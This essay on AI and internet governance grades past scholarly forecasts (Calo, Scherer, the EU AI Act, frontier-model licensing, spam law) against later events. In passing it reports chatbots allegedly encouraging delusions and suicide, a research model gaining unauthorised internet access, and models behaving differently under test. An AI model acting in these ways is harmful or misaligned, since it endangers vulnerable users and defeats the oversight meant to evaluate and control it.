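In *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), Jack Balkin of Yale Law School objected to Calo's method, arguing that lawyers should not separate a technology's characteristics from the way people use it. He expected people to treat robots and AI agents as persons for some purposes and as objects for others, often opportunistically. Air Canada did this in 2024, when it told a Canadian tribunal that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own statements. The tribunal disagreed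 and ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom the chatbot had misled about fares. Balkin's account has aged better than Calo's because it did not depend on the machine having a body.

Calo was right that lawmakers would turn to managing risks in advance. Kaminski, in *The Developing Law of AI*, criticises regulators for relying so heavily on this approach, especially on impact assessments. She thinks it leads them to try to improve harmful systems when they should sometimes ask whether anyone should use those systems at all.

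### Scherer on who would build AI

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), Matthew Scherer, a practising lawyer, contrasted AI with the dangerous technologies of the twentieth century. A nuclear plant needs buildings, equipment and staff on site, so regulators know who is running it and where. AI research, he wrote, needed little visible infrastructure, and people could contribute "from a garage, a dorm room, or the lobby of a train station". His example was scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library that nine people in at least four countries had altered on a single day in April 2015.

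The passage looks badly wrong when quoted alone. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, had 946 megawatts of computing equipment, which would use most of the output of a large nuclear reactor.

But a few pages later Scherer wrote that large, highly visible companies would probably make the most significant advances, particularly if computing power turned out to be crucial. In that case, governments and large corporations might be the only ones able to build strong AI for many years. He had noticed that Google and its rivals were already buying AI firms. This is one of the better forecasts in the literature because he named both the outcome and the condition it depended on.

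His worry about scattered developers still applies after a company releases a model for anyone to download, because people can then modify it privately and no regulator can recall the copies.

Scherer proposed a federal agency that would certify AI systems as safe. Makers of certified systems would have limited liability, while makers of uncertified ones would have to pay for any harm, however careful they had been. No country has tried this.

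### How general-purpose models got into the AI Act

The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021. It sorted AI by what people used it for:

- It banned a few uses, such as "social scores" by public authorities.
- It set detailed requirements for high-risk uses, including hiring, school admissions and medical devices.
- It required chatbots to tell people that they were talking to a machine.
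- It left everything else to voluntary codes.

This scheme covered a general-purpose model only if someone used it for one of the listed purposes. The drafters could have known about such models, since OpenAI had announced GPT-3 in May 2020.

Three months before ChatGPT appeared, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung pointed out in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that the draft EU AI Act did not class foundation models as high-risk. These models are trained on broad data and can be adapted for many purposes. Siegmann and Anderljung added that lawmakers might amend the draft to cover them. European governments were already discussing such amendments, so this was partly a report of current events.

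In December 2022, EU member states agreed to extend some of the high-risk rules to general-purpose systems, leaving the details for later. The European Parliament added specific duties for foundation models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy pushed for codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The dispute nearly ended the negotiations, but Parliament and the member states reached a deal in December.

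Under the final Act, every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

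The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which the Commission had planned from the start, were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and the rules now apply from December 2027 for uses such as hiring and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The rules on general-purpose models, which negotiators added late, have already taken effect.

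### Have European rules spread?

Siegmann and Anderljung forecast that parts of the EU's regime were likely to spread. Companies would sell the EU-compliant version of a product elsewhere because keeping two versions is expensive, and other governments would copy the rules. They expected the EU's influence to matter more than any American or Chinese influence. They also thought negotiators would need one or two more years to finish the Act, and the negotiators took 21 months.

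Some governments copied parts of the EU's AI Act. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, places extra duties on "high-impact" systems. Colorado passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed it before it took effect. Canada's AI bill died in early 2025, and Japan chose a law without penalties. The paper predicted that China was more likely than the United States to borrow from Europe, but China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, before the EU had agreed on any.

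The forecast about companies is harder to judge. Siegmann and Anderljung thought it most likely to hold for medical devices, some software for managing workers and certain legal tools, and the delayed rules cover most of these. An early sign against the forecast came in 2024, when Meta withheld a new model from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation, while releasing it elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung had assumed that the European market was too large for firms to abandon, but a company can evidently keep selling its older products there while holding back a new one.

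They also wrote that the United States was unlikely to adopt stricter legislation than the EU's. That is true of legislation, but in June 2026 the American government forced a company to withdraw its best models, which the EU has never done.

### Licences in theory and in practice

The most influential American proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), had 24 authors, several of them employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. It addressed models capable enough to threaten public safety, for example by helping an amateur make a biological weapon. It gave three reasons why ordinary regulation might fail: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide use, and models spread. For example, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week people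 had posted it publicly. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 adapting it to imitate ChatGPT, though the imitation fell short of the original.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) recommended safety standards written with outside experts, registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing, and a means of enforcement. It treated licences as justified only for the riskiest activities and described them as a potentially excessive burden on the models of the time, though people often remember it as a call for licensing. Others went further that year. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Senate that the company supported licensing requirements, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included licences in their proposed framework, as *Certified Safe* (2024) recounts.

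Congress passed none of this. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California has come closer to the proposal, requiring large developers since January 2026 to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

In June 2026, a Trump administration executive order created a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats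 the resulting system as licensing in practice.

The 2026 arrangement is very different from the licensing that Anderljung and colleagues described. They wanted developers to know the standards in advance and to receive a licence by showing they had met them. Under the 2026 arrangement, a company can lose permission to release a model even though there is no published test for it to pass, and in early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, came closest to predicting this method. In testimony that Anderljung and colleagues quoted, he said the government should be able to stop powerful models from being shared around the world, including with competitors.

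Some early AI governance scholars were right to worry about models before their release. They noted that a company may use a model internally long before it sells access, so a licence required only for deployment might come too late. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for eleven days that September after a research model gained limited internet access.

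The proposal has barely changed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block risky training. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The same objection applies to a 2023 paper with many authors from AI companies, but it doesn't show that the paper was wrong about the dangers.

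### Companion chatbots

In February 2024 a 14-year-old Florida boy, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his conversations with ChatGPT. By October 2026 OpenAI faced more than a dozen private suits as well as cases from nine states, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy in October 2026.

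Calo came closest to predicting that a machine's conversation could harm a person attached to it. He wrote that people form "deep and predictable attachments to machines" and cited the film *Her*, in which a man falls in love with his phone's operating system. But the legal questions he drew from this were about what happens to the machine. He asked whether a person injured while rescuing a robot could claim damages, and how courts should value a beloved robot that someone destroyed. He also discussed Kate Darling's argument that the law might protect social robots from abuse. Neither he nor Darling considered in detail the harm a machine's conversation could do.

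In 2004, Ian Kerr, whom Calo cited, described software bots that companies used to draw information out of consumers. He at least correctly identified companies as the manipulators.

The regulatory proposals did little better. The draft AI Act banned systems that harm people by exploiting vulnerabilities such as their age, which might cover the worst cases, but its specific rule for chatbots only required them to disclose that they were machines. Anderljung and colleagues listed weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and loss of human control. Harm to one lonely teenager was outside their subject, so it would be unfair to count its absence as an error. In February 2023, before any of these lawsuits, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop using Italians' data because of the risk to children and emotionally fragile people.

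CSIS was right that AI would expose old gaps in the law on defective software. American product liability mostly covers physical objects, and Calo expected this limit to cause trouble when robots hurt people. In Garcia's case the problem arose over a chatbot's text. In May 2025 the judge let her treat the Character.AI app as a product for her claims about its design, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could rule on either point. Private settlements, which CSIS noted end many software disputes, set no precedent for later plaintiffs.

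The same article predicted that fights over content would probably break any agreement on AI between the American parties. Conservatives and liberals do argue over political bias in chatbots. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, partly because of fears for children.

### Where the parallel with cyberlaw is weak

Werbach thought that disputes over services such as Uber would end as the early internet disputes had, with new businesses welcoming government and regulators accepting creative solutions. The order was different in AI, where leading companies asked Congress for regulation in 2023 and Congress did not provide it.

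A larger difference is that AI is changing faster than the early web did. The web that a French judge examined in the Yahoo! case in 2000 was still recognisably the one Johnson and Post had described in "Law and Borders" four years earlier. The draft AI Act was out of date 19 months after the Commission published it, when ChatGPT appeared. Anderljung and colleagues wrote in July 2023 that existing models did not yet seem to have severely dangerous abilities. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. Fixed computation thresholds also go out of date quickly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation.

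The number of developers also differs. Nobody owned the early internet, and governments spent years finding the intermediaries through which they could control it. Only a few companies train the most advanced AI models, so the Commerce Department could remove two of those models by dealing with one firm. The analogy fits somewhat better for models that anyone can download, which are as hard to restrict as the songs Barlow wrote about.

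The people writing about AI governance also differ from the early internet law scholars. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) complained in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that legal scholarship had contributed little to the debate over regulating AI, and that computer scientists and technologists dominated it. Scherer had noticed the same shortage eight years earlier. Many of those who wrote about AI governance were close to the people making decisions. Anderljung, who had forecast that EU rules would spread, later served as a vice-chair of one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. A forecast is weaker evidence of foresight when the forecaster helps to bring it about, even if the work is useful.

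### The four questions

| | Problem | Mechanism | Timing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calo (2015) | Partly right. Machine speech and attachment caused disputes, but mostly without robots. | Partly right. Unplanned behaviour and social presence mattered more than bodies. | Undecided. He gave no dates. | Undecided. Nobody created his commission. |
| Scherer (2016) | Partly right. Developers of the leading models are easy to find, but people who modify released models are not. | Right. The need for computing power favoured large firms. | Undecided. He gave no dates. | Undecided. Nobody has tried his certification scheme. |
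| Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) | Partly right. A few countries copied parts of the Act. | Undecided. The rules most likely to change products worldwide do not yet apply. | Right. The EU finished the Act within two years. | Undecided. They asked for rules that could adapt to new abilities. |
| Anderljung and colleagues (2023) | Partly right. Developers now treat some models as dangerous, but no disaster on the scale they feared has occurred. | Partly right. Models spread as they described, but safeguards have stopped some misuse. | Right. They advised regulators to prepare for the next generation of models. | Undecided. The United States has approval without published standards. |

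Scherer is the only writer in either field who gets a better grade for his mechanism than for the problem he identified, and that grade is based on a conditional statement that few people quote.

Seven of the sixteen grades are undecided, and some will stay that way. Others could be decided later. The effect of Europe's high-risk rules on products sold elsewhere can't be measured before December 2027. One of the cases against OpenAI could lead to a ruling sooner on whether a chatbot's words count as speech or as part of a product, unless those cases settle too.

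## How much weight policymakers should give such scholarship

On 1 July 1997 the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which guided American internet policy for years. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. Governments were to avoid new regulations, taxes and tariffs, and to keep any law they needed simple and predictable. The *Framework* justified this by predicting that business models had to change so fast that government rules would probably be "outmoded by the time they are finally enacted", especially rules written for a particular technology.

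The drafters agreed with the exceptionalists that older rules for telephones and television might not fit the internet, and with Easterbrook that lawmakers should mostly leave it alone. Both ideas were common in Washington by then, so the scholars probably deserve only part of the credit or blame.

President Clinton put the framework into effect with an order to federal agencies, the *Memorandum on Electronic Commerce* (1997). Officials had 12 months to get industry to adopt privacy codes and easy-to-use filters for parents, and agencies had to report on their progress every six months.

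The policy was less hands-off than it sounds. The administration also pressed for new copyright treaties, which led to the ban on breaking digital locks, and it backed encryption with "key recovery", meaning spare keys the police could obtain. Congress never made key recovery compulsory. If it had, much of the encryption that now protects web traffic would have been weaker, and police forces would have fought any repeal.

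On privacy, the framework favored self-regulation but included a promise that "we will reevaluate this policy" if that failed. It did not define failure. In May 2000 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told Congress that self-regulation had fallen short and asked for a statute. A new chairman dropped the request the next year.

### The spam law

*Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* (Rebecca Coyne, Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) traces American law on unsolicited e-mail to the Clinton approach. By 2003, 36 states had their own spam laws. Of these, 22 required advertisers to put a label such as "ADV" in the subject line, 26 let recipients sue, and two, California and Delaware, required senders to get permission first.

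In December 2003 Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act (Public Law 108-187). It lets marketers e-mail anyone who hasn't opted out, as long as they don't deceive and they give a physical address. The Act also overrode state laws that specifically regulated commercial e-mail, except for their bans on deception. California's law requiring marketers to get permission first was due to take effect on 1 January 2004, the same day as the federal law, so it was never tested. Senator Ron Wyden, a sponsor, defended overriding state laws by saying that e-mail does not respect "or even recognize" state borders. Johnson and Post had used much the same argument against national governments.

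Congress gave the FTC no extra money or staff to enforce the CAN-SPAM Act, and recipients could not sue. The filtering company MX Logic reported that 97 percent of spam broke the law in 2004. Coyne cites an estimate that spam still makes up nearly half of all e-mail.

Most people see little spam because filters improved. In *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005), the FTC found that less spam was reaching inboxes and gave much of the credit to technology. That supports the framework's case for private solutions. The European Union has required permission for most marketing e-mail since 2002, and Europeans still get spam, so California's similar rule probably wouldn't have ended it either. A few years of data from California would have been better evidence than this comparison with Europe.

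Lessig wanted a law requiring a label on every unsolicited advertisement, with a $10,000 bounty, paid by the spammer, for the first person to track down anyone who left it off. On 1 January 2003 he bet his job on it, promising to resign if Congress passed such a law and it did not substantially reduce spam (Stanford CIS 2003). Lessig would decide whether the law that passed was close enough to his proposal, and Declan McCullagh, who later criticised *Code*, would decide whether it had worked.

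Congress only asked the FTC to study Lessig's two ideas, rewards for identifying spammers and required labels on spam. The FTC thought amateur detectives could make educated guesses about who was behind a message but could not get the bank and network records to prove it. It thought insiders could, but would probably want $100,000 or more. In a later report, the FTC also advised against labels. Nobody tested Lessig's remedy as a whole, but spam had kept growing while 22 states required labels, which is some evidence against labels.

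### The case for waiting

The fullest recent argument for restraint comes from Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, a law review article. Gregory Dickinson, who teaches law at the University of Nebraska, thinks people respond to each new technology with wonder, then fear, then legislation. He gives several reasons to resist the last step:

- Legislators can't gather the detailed, changing information they would need to write good rules.
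- Large companies shape the rules, and small ones can't afford to comply. After Mississippi required age checks on social media, the small network Bluesky left the state.
- Agencies find their own rules so slow and risky to change that they stop updating them.

Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, add that a bad rule in one large market can spread. California's fire-safety standard for furniture became the national standard in practice and put potentially toxic flame retardants in homes across the country. They would rather leave most AI problems to the common law, the general rules that judges develop case by case. A company that keeps publishing a chatbot's statements when it knows they are false can be liable for defamation without any new statute.

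The internet cases give this some support. Congress wrote its ban on breaking digital locks with films and music in mind, but the ban also ended up covering the software in tractors. The drafters of the EU's AI Act had to add general-purpose models late in the process. Ordinary law was enough to settle the dispute over Air Canada's chatbot.

The common law does badly when each victim loses very little. In 1997 CompuServe won a court order against a bulk mailer under the old law of trespass to goods, and the CAN-SPAM Act left state trespass, contract and tort law in place. Spam continued anyway, because hardly anyone will sue over a few wasted seconds. Misused personal data raises the same difficulty.

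Dickinson also quotes a former FTC commissioner who credits the internet's benefits to entrepreneurs' freedom to experiment. Part of that freedom came from Section 230, an early, technology-specific statute that Congress passed because it disliked the common-law ruling in the Prodigy case. If the early internet was a success for restraint, Section 230 was an exception to that restraint.

### The case for acting early

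Businesses become as hard to change as statutes. Dickinson and Frazier warn that a new law creates firms and experts with an interest in keeping it. Having no law also creates firms and experts who want to keep things that way. By the time the EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018, advertising based on tracking paid for much of the web, and Meta was still fighting over consent in 2025. Most American state privacy laws now also use the spam law's opt-out approach by default.

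Harvard Law School reported that at a 2018 anniversary event, Ruth Okediji complained of a "911 mentality" in which lawmakers act only once there is an emergency. She wanted people to ask what cyberspace should look like in 20 years.

FOSTA, which Congress passed amid alarm over Backpage, fits her complaint. Her alternative is harder to defend from the record, because a 20-year plan drawn up by the best scholars of 1998 would have covered user certificates, indecency and domain names but left out harassment and addictive design almost entirely. Following Tim Lee's 2009 advice to let a technology emerge before debating how to regulate it would have avoided some of those mistakes.

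Early laws can also preserve a mistake. The children's privacy law of 1998 responded early to a real problem, but it set the age limit at 13, and that limit still applies.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, had already described this problem in 1980. His shortest version (in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?*, 2012) begins, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time people can see the need, the technology has customers, investors and infrastructure, so changing it is slow and expensive.

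*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares the dilemma with decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds it real but often milder than Collingridge suggested. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new factory emits a known pollutant. They also did well with nuclear power and aviation, where the risks were hard to calculate but a few competent organisations ran the systems and nearly everyone agreed on the need for caution. Regulators struggled when the mechanism of harm was new, when the harm depended on how people used the technology, and when the technology had no clear boundaries. The article puts artificial intelligence in the last group.

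Online tracking should have been one of the easier cases. In 2000, when the industry was still small, Froomkin explained how advertisers followed people between sites. Legislators had the knowledge and power to act, so the dilemma doesn't excuse them. The dilemma applies much better to addictive feeds, because the harm depended on how people used them and few had described it in advance.

Controls imposed late can still take effect quickly. Apple needed only one software update to change how iPhone apps track people, because it controlled every iPhone. Governments have similar control over the few companies that train the strongest AI models, but not over models that anyone can download.

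According to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge put less weight on better forecasting than on making decisions that people could correct cheaply. That meant keeping several options open, avoiding large fixed costs and finding mistakes quickly. They also criticise him for not explaining who should have a say in such decisions, or how people with little power would get a real say. Kenneth Zeran had little power in this sense, since he couldn't sue anyone over the AOL advertisements.

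### Weight by type of claim

The early internet scholars' record, including the tally of twelve predictions, suggests that policymakers should give different weight to different kinds of claim.

| Claim | Weight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A named problem, with a mechanism and someone who gains by causing it | High | Perritt on networks dropping risky users; Froomkin on cheaply bought consent |
| A remedy that someone has the power and a reason to enforce | Moderate | Domain-name arbitration; fixed damages in Illinois |
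| A remedy that needs untested technology | Low | P3P; PICS labels |
| Control is impossible | Low | Johnson and Post on borders and filters |
| A date | Low | Lessig on certificates and copyright locks |

Lessig's prediction about certificates seems to be an exception to the first rule. He named a problem, a mechanism and an interested party, the online shops, but he was wrong about what they wanted. A policymaker in 1999 could have checked whether anyone was already doing on a small scale what the scholar expected to become widespread. DoubleClick was already tracking readers across many sites, but ordinary shops were selling to customers without certificates.

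Claims that control is impossible deserve more weight when a single failure defeats the control, as with copy protection on songs. A single leak may likewise defeat control of a dangerous AI model.

A scholar can also be right about a problem and wrong about the cure, so the two need separate estimates. A rule is worth adopting, roughly, when

p × q × B > C

where p is the chance that the problem is real, q is the chance that the rule would fix it, B is the harm it would then prevent and C is the cost of the rule. Suppose p is 80 percent and q is 30 percent. These are invented figures, but they fit a scholar who is good at problems and untested on remedies. Multiplied together they give 24 percent, so the harm prevented must be more than four times the cost. Someone who applied the 80 percent to the whole proposal would accept a rule that prevented only 1.25 times its cost.

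The weights come from the same predictions they are meant to explain, and nobody has tested them on a different set of predictions. They also don't help with problems that no scholar mentioned.

### Outside testing of frontier models

Dario Amodei's November 2026 plan included mandatory outside testing of the most advanced AI models. The proposal rests on several claims that deserve different weights.

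One claim is that developers will miss or play down dangers in their own models. They have a clear incentive to look less hard, because a bad test result delays a release while rivals go ahead. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 suggests that dangers do get past developers. But OpenAI reported the episode itself, and Anthropic had tightened its safeguards in 2025 without a law requiring it to. The claim still deserves fairly high weight.

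Policymakers should give much less weight to the claim that outside testers will find what developers miss. Testers need skill and full access, and a model may behave differently under test. Privacy seals are a discouraging precedent, since TRUSTe's seal covered RealNetworks' website but not the software that was tracking its users. An AI tester could likewise approve the public version of a model while the company ran a more dangerous one internally. Dickinson and Frazier warn that audits without funded expertise produce only the appearance of oversight.

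Lawmakers also have to decide which models the duty covers. Bills in California and New York set a threshold for the computation used in training, but Dickinson and Frazier object that many more models than intended will soon pass any fixed threshold. A forecast of when models will become dangerous is also a poor basis for the duty's starting date, because early scholars got dates wrong more often than anything else.

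These weights support requiring companies to report incidents and their own test results now. CSIS found that many firms joined a voluntary American scheme for sharing information about cyber threats, but few shared anything useful. Aviation did better with a system in which airlines send reports to Mitre, a non-profit research organisation, which circulates them anonymously. Outside testing could start at the same time, for a fixed period and with publicly funded testers. The government could check the testers by giving them a model with a known dangerous ability and seeing whether they find it. Until they usually do, making a release depend on their verdict makes little sense.

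People who expect AI to cause mass deaths will find this much too slow. In the formula, a large enough B outweighs a small q. They are right that lawsuits can't repair a catastrophe and that a bankrupt company can't pay for one. But a large enough B would justify almost any rule, including a test that detects nothing and gives false reassurance, so the chance that the test works still matters.

### Rules that are easier to correct

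Governments can make mistakes cheaper in several ways, and each has its own weakness.

A scheduled review of a law works better if someone other than the enforcing agency does it, against a measure chosen in advance. The CAN-SPAM Act required the FTC, which enforced it, to report within two years on whether the law was working and what Congress should change. Congress had not defined success. The FTC called the Act effective, partly because legitimate marketers were obeying it, and recommended no changes. Congress can ignore even an independent review. It left FOSTA unchanged after federal auditors found that prosecutors had hardly used it.

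A law with a sunset clause expires unless the legislature renews it. The deadline helped in 2015, when the provision behind the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records was due to expire and Congress ended the programme. But companies may wait for a temporary law to lapse instead of complying, and a well-organised lobby can end it by blocking the renewal vote. People who need a temporary rule, such as farmers who rely on exemptions to repair their tractors, also have to keep seeking its renewal.

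**Rules triggered by evidence.** Dickinson and Frazier suggest "sunrise" clauses, under which a law takes effect only when a condition is met, for example when the regulator has the expertise to enforce it. Opponents can then block the law by refusing to fund the regulator. The Clinton administration's promise on privacy also had a kind of trigger, but nobody had defined what evidence would activate it. A useful trigger should specify what is measured, what level activates the rule, and who decides whether that level has been reached.

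Reporting duties cost less than most rules and produce the evidence that the other rules depend on, but they can become mere paperwork. An American environmental impact statement may cost between $250,000 and $2 million, according to Dickinson and Frazier, and government auditors have found little information on what the process achieves. Companies will also leave out whatever might be used against them in court, so aviation's anonymous reporting system is a better model than a public register.

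Congress could also have let the states' spam laws run for a few years before overriding them. Coyne sees the same mistake coming in the campaign for a federal law to replace state AI rules. The industry answers that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow, which is true, especially for small firms. A compromise would be to override state laws only where the federal rule has already been in force long enough to compare with them.

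### What scholars could do

Scholars could state probabilities. This would let a policymaker compare two scholars who both wrote "likely", and it would make each scholar consider how the prediction could be wrong. However, a number from someone with no forecasting record can seem more precise than it is.

A missed date can also discredit a sound warning. Someone who dismissed Lessig in 2009 because the age checks he predicted hadn't come would have been surprised in 2023. Scholars could reduce this risk by giving probabilities for more than one date, such as "an even chance by 2010 and 80 percent by 2025". They may protect themselves by choosing distant dates, but readers can notice that.

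The most useful thing scholars could add to their predictions is a condition that would prove them wrong. Lessig's wager had one, along with a judge he hadn't chosen for friendliness and a real penalty if he lost. But the bet depended on Congress passing his law, and Congress didn't. Most proposals for new laws have this problem. Lessig could also have bet on the 22 states that already required labels, predicting how much less unlabelled spam their residents would get after a year. This would have been a weaker test of his idea, because state laws reached few spammers elsewhere and offered no $10,000 bounty, but the result could have been checked.
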